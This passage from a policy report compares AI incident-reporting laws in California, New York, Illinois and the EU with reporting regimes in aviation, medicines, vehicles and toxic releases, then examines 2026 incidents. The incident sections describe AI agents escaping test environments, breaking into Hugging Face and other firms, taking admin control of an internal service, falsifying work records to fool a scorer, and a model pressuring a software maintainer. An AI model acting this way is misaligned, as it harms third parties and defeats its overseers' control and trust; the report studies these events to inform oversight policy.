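Illinois could learn from the audits whether companies follow their frameworks and whether the managers responsible have real authority. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the state gets a redacted copy of the audit report, even if it asks for access. The required audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks and related disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would therefore check whether a company follows its own procedure for identifying incidents, but need not check whether it reported the incidents it found.

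The New York and Illinois laws cover unreleased models, but they don't require companies to report most near misses, for the same reason that California's law doesn't. From 2027, the two states will learn about incidents sooner than California does, but only about the same narrow range of events.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

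According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the $20 million break-in that SB 53 would probably miss could well be reportable in Europe.

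Companies complain that the definition is vague. For instance, it sets no numerical threshold for "serious". The definition also refers to an AI *system*, a product built around a model, whereas Article 55 regulates the models themselves. The Commission has drafted guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that this guidance does not address the Article 55 duty, though companies may use it as a reference point.

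The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply, sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In November 2025, the European Commission published a reporting template whose fields match the information the code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also expects companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the traces of an incident are easily lost or overwritten. To make companies less afraid to report, it has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act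 legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

European officials could learn what a company plans to do about a failure, information that California's form does not require. A Commission spokesperson told reporters in September 2026 that companies have to be precise about the measures they intend to take. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

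The duty to report is unclear for near misses. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so, as The Next Web points out, no deadline obviously applied. In another case that month, known as RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. For now, what the AI Office receives about such events depends largely on how each company interprets the definition of a serious incident.

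Reporting on unreleased models is also disputed. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal research model it never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was still reportable, but that future ones may not be. When the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October, lawyers disagreed about whether the act applied, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A company that uses an unreleased model for everyday work, not just research, would have a weaker claim to the exemption. SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on unreleased models, though it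 covers far fewer kinds of harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 | Yes; fines since August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days in the code |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
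| Near misses | Only some deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | No clear duty |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Yearly official summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None in Article 55 |

### How low should the threshold be?

Critics of the American threshold can point out that it requires reports mainly when the government needs them least. Officials would hear about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage without any AI law, though they might not immediately know that a model was to blame. They are much less likely to hear that someone copied a model's weights but hasn't used them yet, or that an agent got out of its test environment but did no damage. Yet these events could warn them in time to change the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press stories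 and tips, which are also rarer when an incident does no harm.

While SB 53 was before the legislature, industry groups argued for keeping the duties narrow. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the quarterly summaries unnecessary. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the information from Cal OES, which could make the public less safe. They also said that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Each of these problems would grow if companies had to report more events.

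A lower threshold could also make important reports harder to find. Developers run many tests, and requiring them to report every time a model ignored an instruction might produce thousands of filings. Cal OES would have to review all of them, because SB 53 lets it skip only reports from members of the public. Companies afraid of a fine would probably report too much, and overworked staff might stop reading carefully.

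The security objection justifies protecting the reports and keeping technical details out of them, but it is a weak reason not to collect them. Companies have already won an exemption from public-records law, which makes it less embarrassing to admit a near miss. Filling in a form with four facts takes little work. Deciding whether an event qualifies is harder, though a lower threshold could make that easier. A company can tell whether an outsider has gained access to its weights much more easily than it can tell whether an episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

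The danger of too many reports is more serious, but it depends on which events the law adds. As the worked example showed, a broad reporting duty can be worth the false alarms if officials read the reports. A legislature could add any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission. Both should be fairly rare and easy to recognise. Companies could list lesser misbehaviour by their models in the summaries they already send every three months. Cal OES would need more staff than under a law that covers only disasters, but it would not have to read about every case of a model disobeying instructions.

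## What have reporting rules in other industries taught regulators?

Regulators of aircraft, medicines, cars and factories have long relied on reports from the people they oversee, and several ask about far less serious events than California does. Researchers and officials have checked some of these reports against other evidence, which gives an idea of how much goes unreported.

### Aviation

Before 1976, American pilots reported hazards to their own airline, and no mechanism existed for sharing the warnings with other airlines (NASA, 2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in the first six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. The FAA gave the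 job of collecting them to NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots. The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. They can report hazards and near misses as well as mishaps, and the FAA grants them limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, and has received more than two million in total. NASA (2017) counts more than 6,350 alert messages from the first 1,485,000 reports, or about one for every 234.

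The 1975 failure of the FAA's reporting scheme had the clearest effect on a later rule. The FAA learned that pilots would not report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, and it redesigned the scheme within about a year. Tracing a particular flying rule to any of the two million reports is harder, partly because they are confidential and partly because an alert can get a hazard fixed without a new rule.

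### Medicines

Drug regulators rely on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects. Researchers can measure under-reporting by counting the side effects in hospital records or a closely monitored group of patients, then checking how many were reported to the regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median under-reporting rate was 94 percent.

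Doctors often fail to report even severe drug reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, so a doctor is unlikely to overlook it. Yet Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of the country's 674 cases over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Reporting was much better at one Australian centre, where 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

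Most of these doctors had no product to protect. They presumably didn't report because they were busy, unsure of the cause, or unaware that anybody wanted to know. Manufacturers have stronger motives for concealment, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Fines can deter concealment, but they do little to get reports from people who are busy or unsure.

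Drug regulators can at least compare reports with how much a drug is used. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that active monitoring found per 10,000 doses used. A regulator that knows the gap between the two rates can correct for it. The studies behind these figures measured underreporting but did not trace any later rule to the reports, so the drug case is better evidence about collecting information than about using it.

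### Automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. The order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The agency's older rules were little help in monitoring these systems. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that under those rules manufacturers reported only quarterly, could leave out a death unless somebody had alleged a defect, and did not have to identify vehicles with these systems.

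NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. A crash can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline runs from when a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a definition that spared companies subjective judgments. SB 53's test for deception by a model requires such a judgment. NHTSA expects some 110 companies to submit about 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours, and it publishes most of their contents.

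In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, over 22 incidents. None had injured anyone, so a law that covered only physical injuries would not have required Waymo to report any of them. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 17 crashes, which Waymo had reported under the agency's crash-reporting order. The agency learned of the other incidents, such as cars driving in the wrong lane towards oncoming traffic, from public sources, because Waymo did not have to report incidents without a crash.

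NHTSA learned about a defect in Waymo's software from incident reports, but the reports may not have got it fixed any sooner. The agency asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains, and the company told it about nine more. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) says that the company had already spotted the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. It had updated every affected car by late December 2024, more than four months before the recall. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) says that the agency closed the case after 14 months and two recalls.

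Another investigation began with four mandated reports of Tesla cars that crashed in glare, fog or dust while using the company's Full Self-Driving software. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes and moved to a deeper engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. The day after reporting it, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the duty to report prompted the update.

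NHTSA has also had to check that companies report crashes on time and in full. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous reports months after the crashes occurred. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, paid a $1.5 million penalty after failing to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian, according to Chapman's *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (2024). Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details about its driving system's role to four of them.

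The order has most clearly influenced later rules through NHTSA's own amendments to it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment drew on what the agency's staff had found useful. Staff had often taken several days to follow up on reports that companies had rushed to file within one day, so the agency extended that deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring many reports of minor damage and duplicate reports of the same crash. Companies no longer have to file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report, which saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had nothing to report or failed to report it.

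NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It is also developing tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road, which it hopes to finalize before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links that effort to recent incidents in which Waymo cars sped through construction zones and failed to stop for school buses. Many such incidents involve no crash, so the mandated reports can't be the only reason for the planned tests.

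### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory requires certain American facilities to report each year the amounts of toxic chemicals they release into air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the facilities' own estimates, so a fall in reported emissions may reflect a change in the estimates rather than a drop in pollution.

Large drops in reported air emissions have not always matched the readings from EPA's own pollution monitors. Another check uses Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30 percent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Many sets of numbers that range widely in size follow it, but figures that people guess or invent rarely do. Companies' figures for lead and nitric acid departed from it, which suggests that some of their estimates were inaccurate, although the test can't show which ones or why.

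Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same method to look for changes in companies' reports around a major 2001 rule change for lead. They found that accuracy had improved, but called the improvement a puzzle. According to the Mercatus Center, that change and a 1999 rule for toxic chemicals that persist in the environment both expanded the inventory. As with vehicles, the later rules that are easiest to trace are changes to what companies must report.

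False reports can also make a place look more dangerous than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated a hot spot of cancer-causing air that the inventory showed in Portland and found that it wasn't real. To catch errors, EPA analysts look for implausible reports, such as one from a facility that keeps large quantities of an easily evaporated chemical but claims to release little of it into the air. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* also describes checks for facilities that gave different figures to other EPA programmes.

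### What made the reports useful

NHTSA began by requiring a report of every crash in which an automated driving system was in use, and it raised the threshold only after reading thousands of reports. By then, its staff could judge which ones had helped investigators. An agency that starts with a high threshold never sees the events it excludes, so it has no comparable way to learn whether the threshold is too high. NHTSA could also make these changes by amending its own order, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law.

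Even so, NHTSA refuses to require reports of near misses, because reporting them would add to companies' work. It relies on complaints and news stories to fill the gap. In a separate investigation of possible traffic violations by Tesla's software, the agency drew on 62 complaints and 4 media reports as well as 14 mandated reports. This works on public roads, where strangers notice a car running a red light, but not inside an AI company.

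Protecting people who report incidents matters more when few others know what happened. Often only the crew knows about a near miss in the air, so the FAA had to make it safe for them to report it. NHTSA offers companies no immunity and publishes what they send, yet it receives thousands of reports a year. Police, victims and journalists also know about many crashes, and the agency compares their accounts with the companies' reports. An AI law could combine the two approaches by promising not to fine a company for a near miss that it reports promptly, while keeping heavy fines for concealment. The state would then sometimes have to forgive carelessness.

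To calculate how often incidents occur, regulators also need to know how much a product was used. If one company reports 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the second company's crash rate is twice as high. NHTSA's order doesn't collect mileage or fleet size. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes because its cars transmit better data. NHTSA can still spot a defect from a cluster of similar crashes, as it did when Waymo cars hit gates and chains, but it can't rank companies by safety from the reports alone.

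A short report is enough if the agency can ask for more information. NHTSA rejected proposals to require independent verification of each report, arguing that this would cause delay and that it could investigate the important cases itself. Its follow-up with Waymo and Tesla uncovered further crashes, but Cal OES has no comparable power to follow up on the reports it receives.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

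Like car companies, AI developers usually have the best data on their products' failures, can change those products remotely, and could lose money under stricter rules. A broad duty to report recognisable events, with power to follow up, should therefore help officials learn about AI much as it helped NHTSA. The comparison is weaker for the statistics that regulators compile from large numbers of reports.

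SB 53 covers only a handful of large developers, while NHTSA's order covers about 110 companies and aviation reporting covers a whole profession of pilots. The small number helps officials, who could read every report and get to know every safety team. But it also prevents them from keeping a company anonymous, and one uncooperative company could leave a large gap, since a leading developer's missing report could be the most important one of the year. In Minnesota, by contrast, an enforcement drive found many facilities that had failed to report toxic releases, but they tended to be small polluters, so the totals hardly changed.

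AI models also change faster than regulators investigate. NHTSA chose monthly rather than quarterly reports of minor crashes partly because manufacturers can update vehicle software remotely. Its Waymo investigation took 14 months, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. Findings about a particular model would then be of little use, but those about how the company controls its agents' access to outside networks, or how long it takes to notice a breach, would stay useful for longer.

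Nobody has agreed on a denominator for AI incident rates. Suppose a company reports two break-ins by its agents one year and four the next, while its users double and its agents' working hours grow tenfold. The rate per user is unchanged, but the rate per hour has fallen by 80 percent. Neither rate accounts for how capable the agents were or what they had access to. Officials could require several measures of use with each report, but they would still have to decide which one best reflects the danger.

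The biggest difference is the size of the possible harm. NHTSA could open an investigation after four similar crashes. Nobody could responsibly wait for four AI catastrophes, and not having had one is weak evidence of safety. If every new model carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be a 37 percent chance of releasing 100 models without one. Only near misses could safely happen often enough for officials to learn from them, and the American state laws mostly don't cover them.

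Reports of near misses may not be enough either. A pilot who narrowly avoids a hill has met the same hazard that could kill the next crew, but an AI agent that leaves a badly configured test environment may have little in common with a more capable model that deliberately evades control. If the causes differ, officials could collect hundreds of reports of the first kind of failure and remain unprepared for the second, more dangerous kind. They would also need tests and research aimed directly at the second kind.

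## Did incident reporting reveal the AI hacking incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models from at least four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. No physical injuries were reported, so most of these incidents resembled the near misses that the American state laws leave out. They were also the first serious test of SB 53, which had been in force for about six months when the largest of them began. Governments and the public learned a lot about the incidents, but hardly any of that information is known to have come from legally required reports.

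### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model powered them. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder.

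OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, already on the market, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. For the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and it had tried to keep the agents off the open internet. The agents got onto it anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to get it.

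OpenAI did not notice the intrusion while it was happening. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to examine what agents in the test had done, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that an OpenAI address had turned up in its own investigation of the attack.

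OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside an internal software service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. It shut the service down, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The July announcement mentioned none of this. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

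A lower reporting threshold might have given California earlier warning. If the state had required companies to report within 15 days of finding that a model had got out of its test environment, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under SB 53, even if the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, the report would not have been due until early August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

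An early report might not have prevented the attack. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to halt a test, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. But somebody would have had to decide whether to file it, which might have brought the problem to those leaders sooner.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not explain why,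 and presented this as something Bauer-Kahan had already mentioned. She had earlier described a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm, and none of those three fits what happened. No published account describes anyone stealing or altering a frontier model's weights, and the known damage to Hugging Face was far from catastrophic. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

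The remaining category, deception of the developer, is the only one that might have applied. Neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned it in their exchange. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it, and describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

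In July, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had considered that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it unclear whether it covered the incident. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the act's exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skill on a set task. Their greatest doubt was whether the incident showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since it had caused limited financial harm and no injuries. They also objected to the law's design, because a company may have to investigate an incident to find out whether it must report it.

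*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the broadcaster KQED, gave a simpler explanation, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to deception, and only when the test is meant to provoke it. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it even though the agents were taking a test.

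The case for reporting became stronger after the hearing. On 26 August three outside investigators published evidence that the agents had tried to conceal their cheating (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that agents had researched how to fake or delete the records of their own work because the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read those records to check how they had solved the task. About 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

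A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that fooling a test's scorer is different from subverting the company's controls or monitoring. It is also unclear whether there was a material increase in catastrophic risk, since the act includes no way to measure one. But the agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and evade their developer's control, though on a small scale, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

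Cal OES later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true but doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the deception category. On the evidence available by late August, OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not filing a report, though Cal OES also had reasonable grounds to ask for one.

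### How the other incidents came to light

At the hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, whose names were very similar to those of the intended targets. The models reached those systems through an internet connection that an outside firm running the tests had left open, not by breaking out of the test environment. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic made the cases public on 30 July and said it had notified the organisations.

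By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in any of the four, so they fit SB 53's deception category even less well than the Hugging Face attack. Guru also told legislators that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not cover an incident caused by that model alone, however serious.

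The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came across another case during one of its own tests in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. Because the government was running the test, it did not need Anthropic to report the incident.

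Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Both companies acknowledged the incidents within about two months of a July KQED report, which had listed them among the developers that had revealed no such events and warned that this didn't prove that none had occurred.

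Another OpenAI case, the takeover of the German wiki in May, took much longer to become public. Reuters revealed the connection to OpenAI in early September, about seven weeks after the company began publishing information about the Hugging Face attack.

| Incident | How it became known | Known mandated filing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Victim announced the attack; OpenAI then identified its models | None |
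| OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site; public on 20 July | Voluntary disclosure | None |
| Four Anthropic cases, disclosed from 30 July to 9 September | Voluntary disclosure; a log review prompted by OpenAI's announcement found the first three | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 targets a software project, July | Government tester | None |
| Meta model enters another company's systems, public in August | Company confirmation and press coverage | None |
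| Google models enter three companies' systems, public in September | Company confirmation and press coverage | None |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website, May | Journalists, in September | Report to the EU's AI Office |

Snow told the hearing that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents known by then had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal duty to report. In the Hugging Face case, this understates the victim's role. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

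### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the researchers told the company that the first set of data was incomplete, and it invited them back twice, for six days in total.

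Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents had spent most of their effort learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

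This is far more detail than SB 53's four-fact form would have produced. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the hacking, and they could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems. The period under review ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess:

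- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had spread
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern

The inquiry could therefore explain the agents' conduct much better than the company's. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the early warnings, but the investigators' remit did not include checking it.

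OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to be tactful that officials with subpoena power don't have.

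### What investigations with legal powers added

Several authorities opened inquiries after the incidents became public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. The investigation could cover what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, which the invited researchers had agreed not to examine. No findings are publicly known. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for important records, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

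The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need an AI law. Its inquiry may produce more information than SB 53 has produced, but the agency is looking for violations of consumer law and need not explain to legislators how AI agents fail.

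By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would not cover a dangerous model while its developer is finding out what it can do. Their argument is stronger for the unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack and was already on the market. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

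These inquiries can get documents that companies would not volunteer, but all of them followed public disclosures by companies, a victim or journalists. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had kept quiet, the authorities might not have known there was anything to investigate.

### How many mandatory reports are known?

OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office about the German wiki is the only publicly known filing about these incidents under any of the four laws. The EU's reporting duty has therefore produced at least one report of an event that caused no demonstrated harm. California's law would probably not have required that report. It is unclear whether the report reached officials before Reuters published its story.

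No critical safety incident report to Cal OES is publicly known, but some may exist because the reports are confidential. Snow did not answer yes or no when Bauer-Kahan asked. The public probably could not have told whether Cal OES had received no reports or ten. The office's first yearly summary may give the number of reports.

It is also unclear whether the office has received any of large developers' regular summaries of risks from internal use. Snow said only that it "can receive" them. The summaries could cover systems like OpenAI's unreleased research model, so one of them might have mentioned the warnings from May and June. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

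New York and Illinois have no filings to count, because their reporting duties have not yet begun.

### Did the laws encourage companies to speak up?

Defenders of reporting laws can reply that counting formal filings misses part of the benefit. A company that might have to report an incident has reason to keep better logs and to decide in advance who will investigate. It may also prefer to publish an embarrassing incident itself so that a regulator doesn't later accuse it of hiding one. On this view, the laws helped prompt the voluntary disclosures of 2026, even though no law required them.

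Anthropic's disclosures fit this account best. The company searched its logs and announced break-ins that the affected organisations might never have traced to it. Snow told legislators that businesses had been harmed without knowing what was happening. SB 53 also gave Cal OES a reason to contact developers after the incidents and brief them on their duties, which might lead them to report sooner next time.

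However, Anthropic gave a different reason for its search. Guru said that the company reviewed its logs because of OpenAI's announcement, which came after Hugging Face had gone public. Hugging Face also had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI was unlikely to keep its role secret for long. Pressure from a victim explains the timing better than a law that the state said did not apply.

The earlier events fit the defenders' reply even less well. SB 53 was already in force in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company published nothing about it until after the Hugging Face attack. Journalists revealed the takeover of the German website. OpenAI's leaders may have failed to understand the early warnings rather than deliberately hidden them, but that would mean the law had not made the company good at recognising its own incidents.

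The laws may still have had an effect, but nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved in 2026 without SB 53. Anthropic had supported the bill and might have been unusually open anyway. The evidence shows that voluntary disclosure can be much more informative than a mandated form. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long detection took and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI had answered those three questions by the end of August. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' own accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

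Under voluntary disclosure, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, a weakness Arnold and Llerena also point out. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about their incidents, and both then received subpoenas. A competitor could reasonably conclude that saying little is safer. A mandatory rule with a lower threshold would reduce the advantage of saying little, because every company would have to report the same kinds of event.

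A confidential report to the state would not have served the same purpose as OpenAI's public announcement, though. Anthropic found its first three cases because it read about OpenAI's. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic would have had no reason to check its logs unless the office warned other developers, as NASA does in aviation. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to do so.

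## What have published safety plans and model reports revealed?

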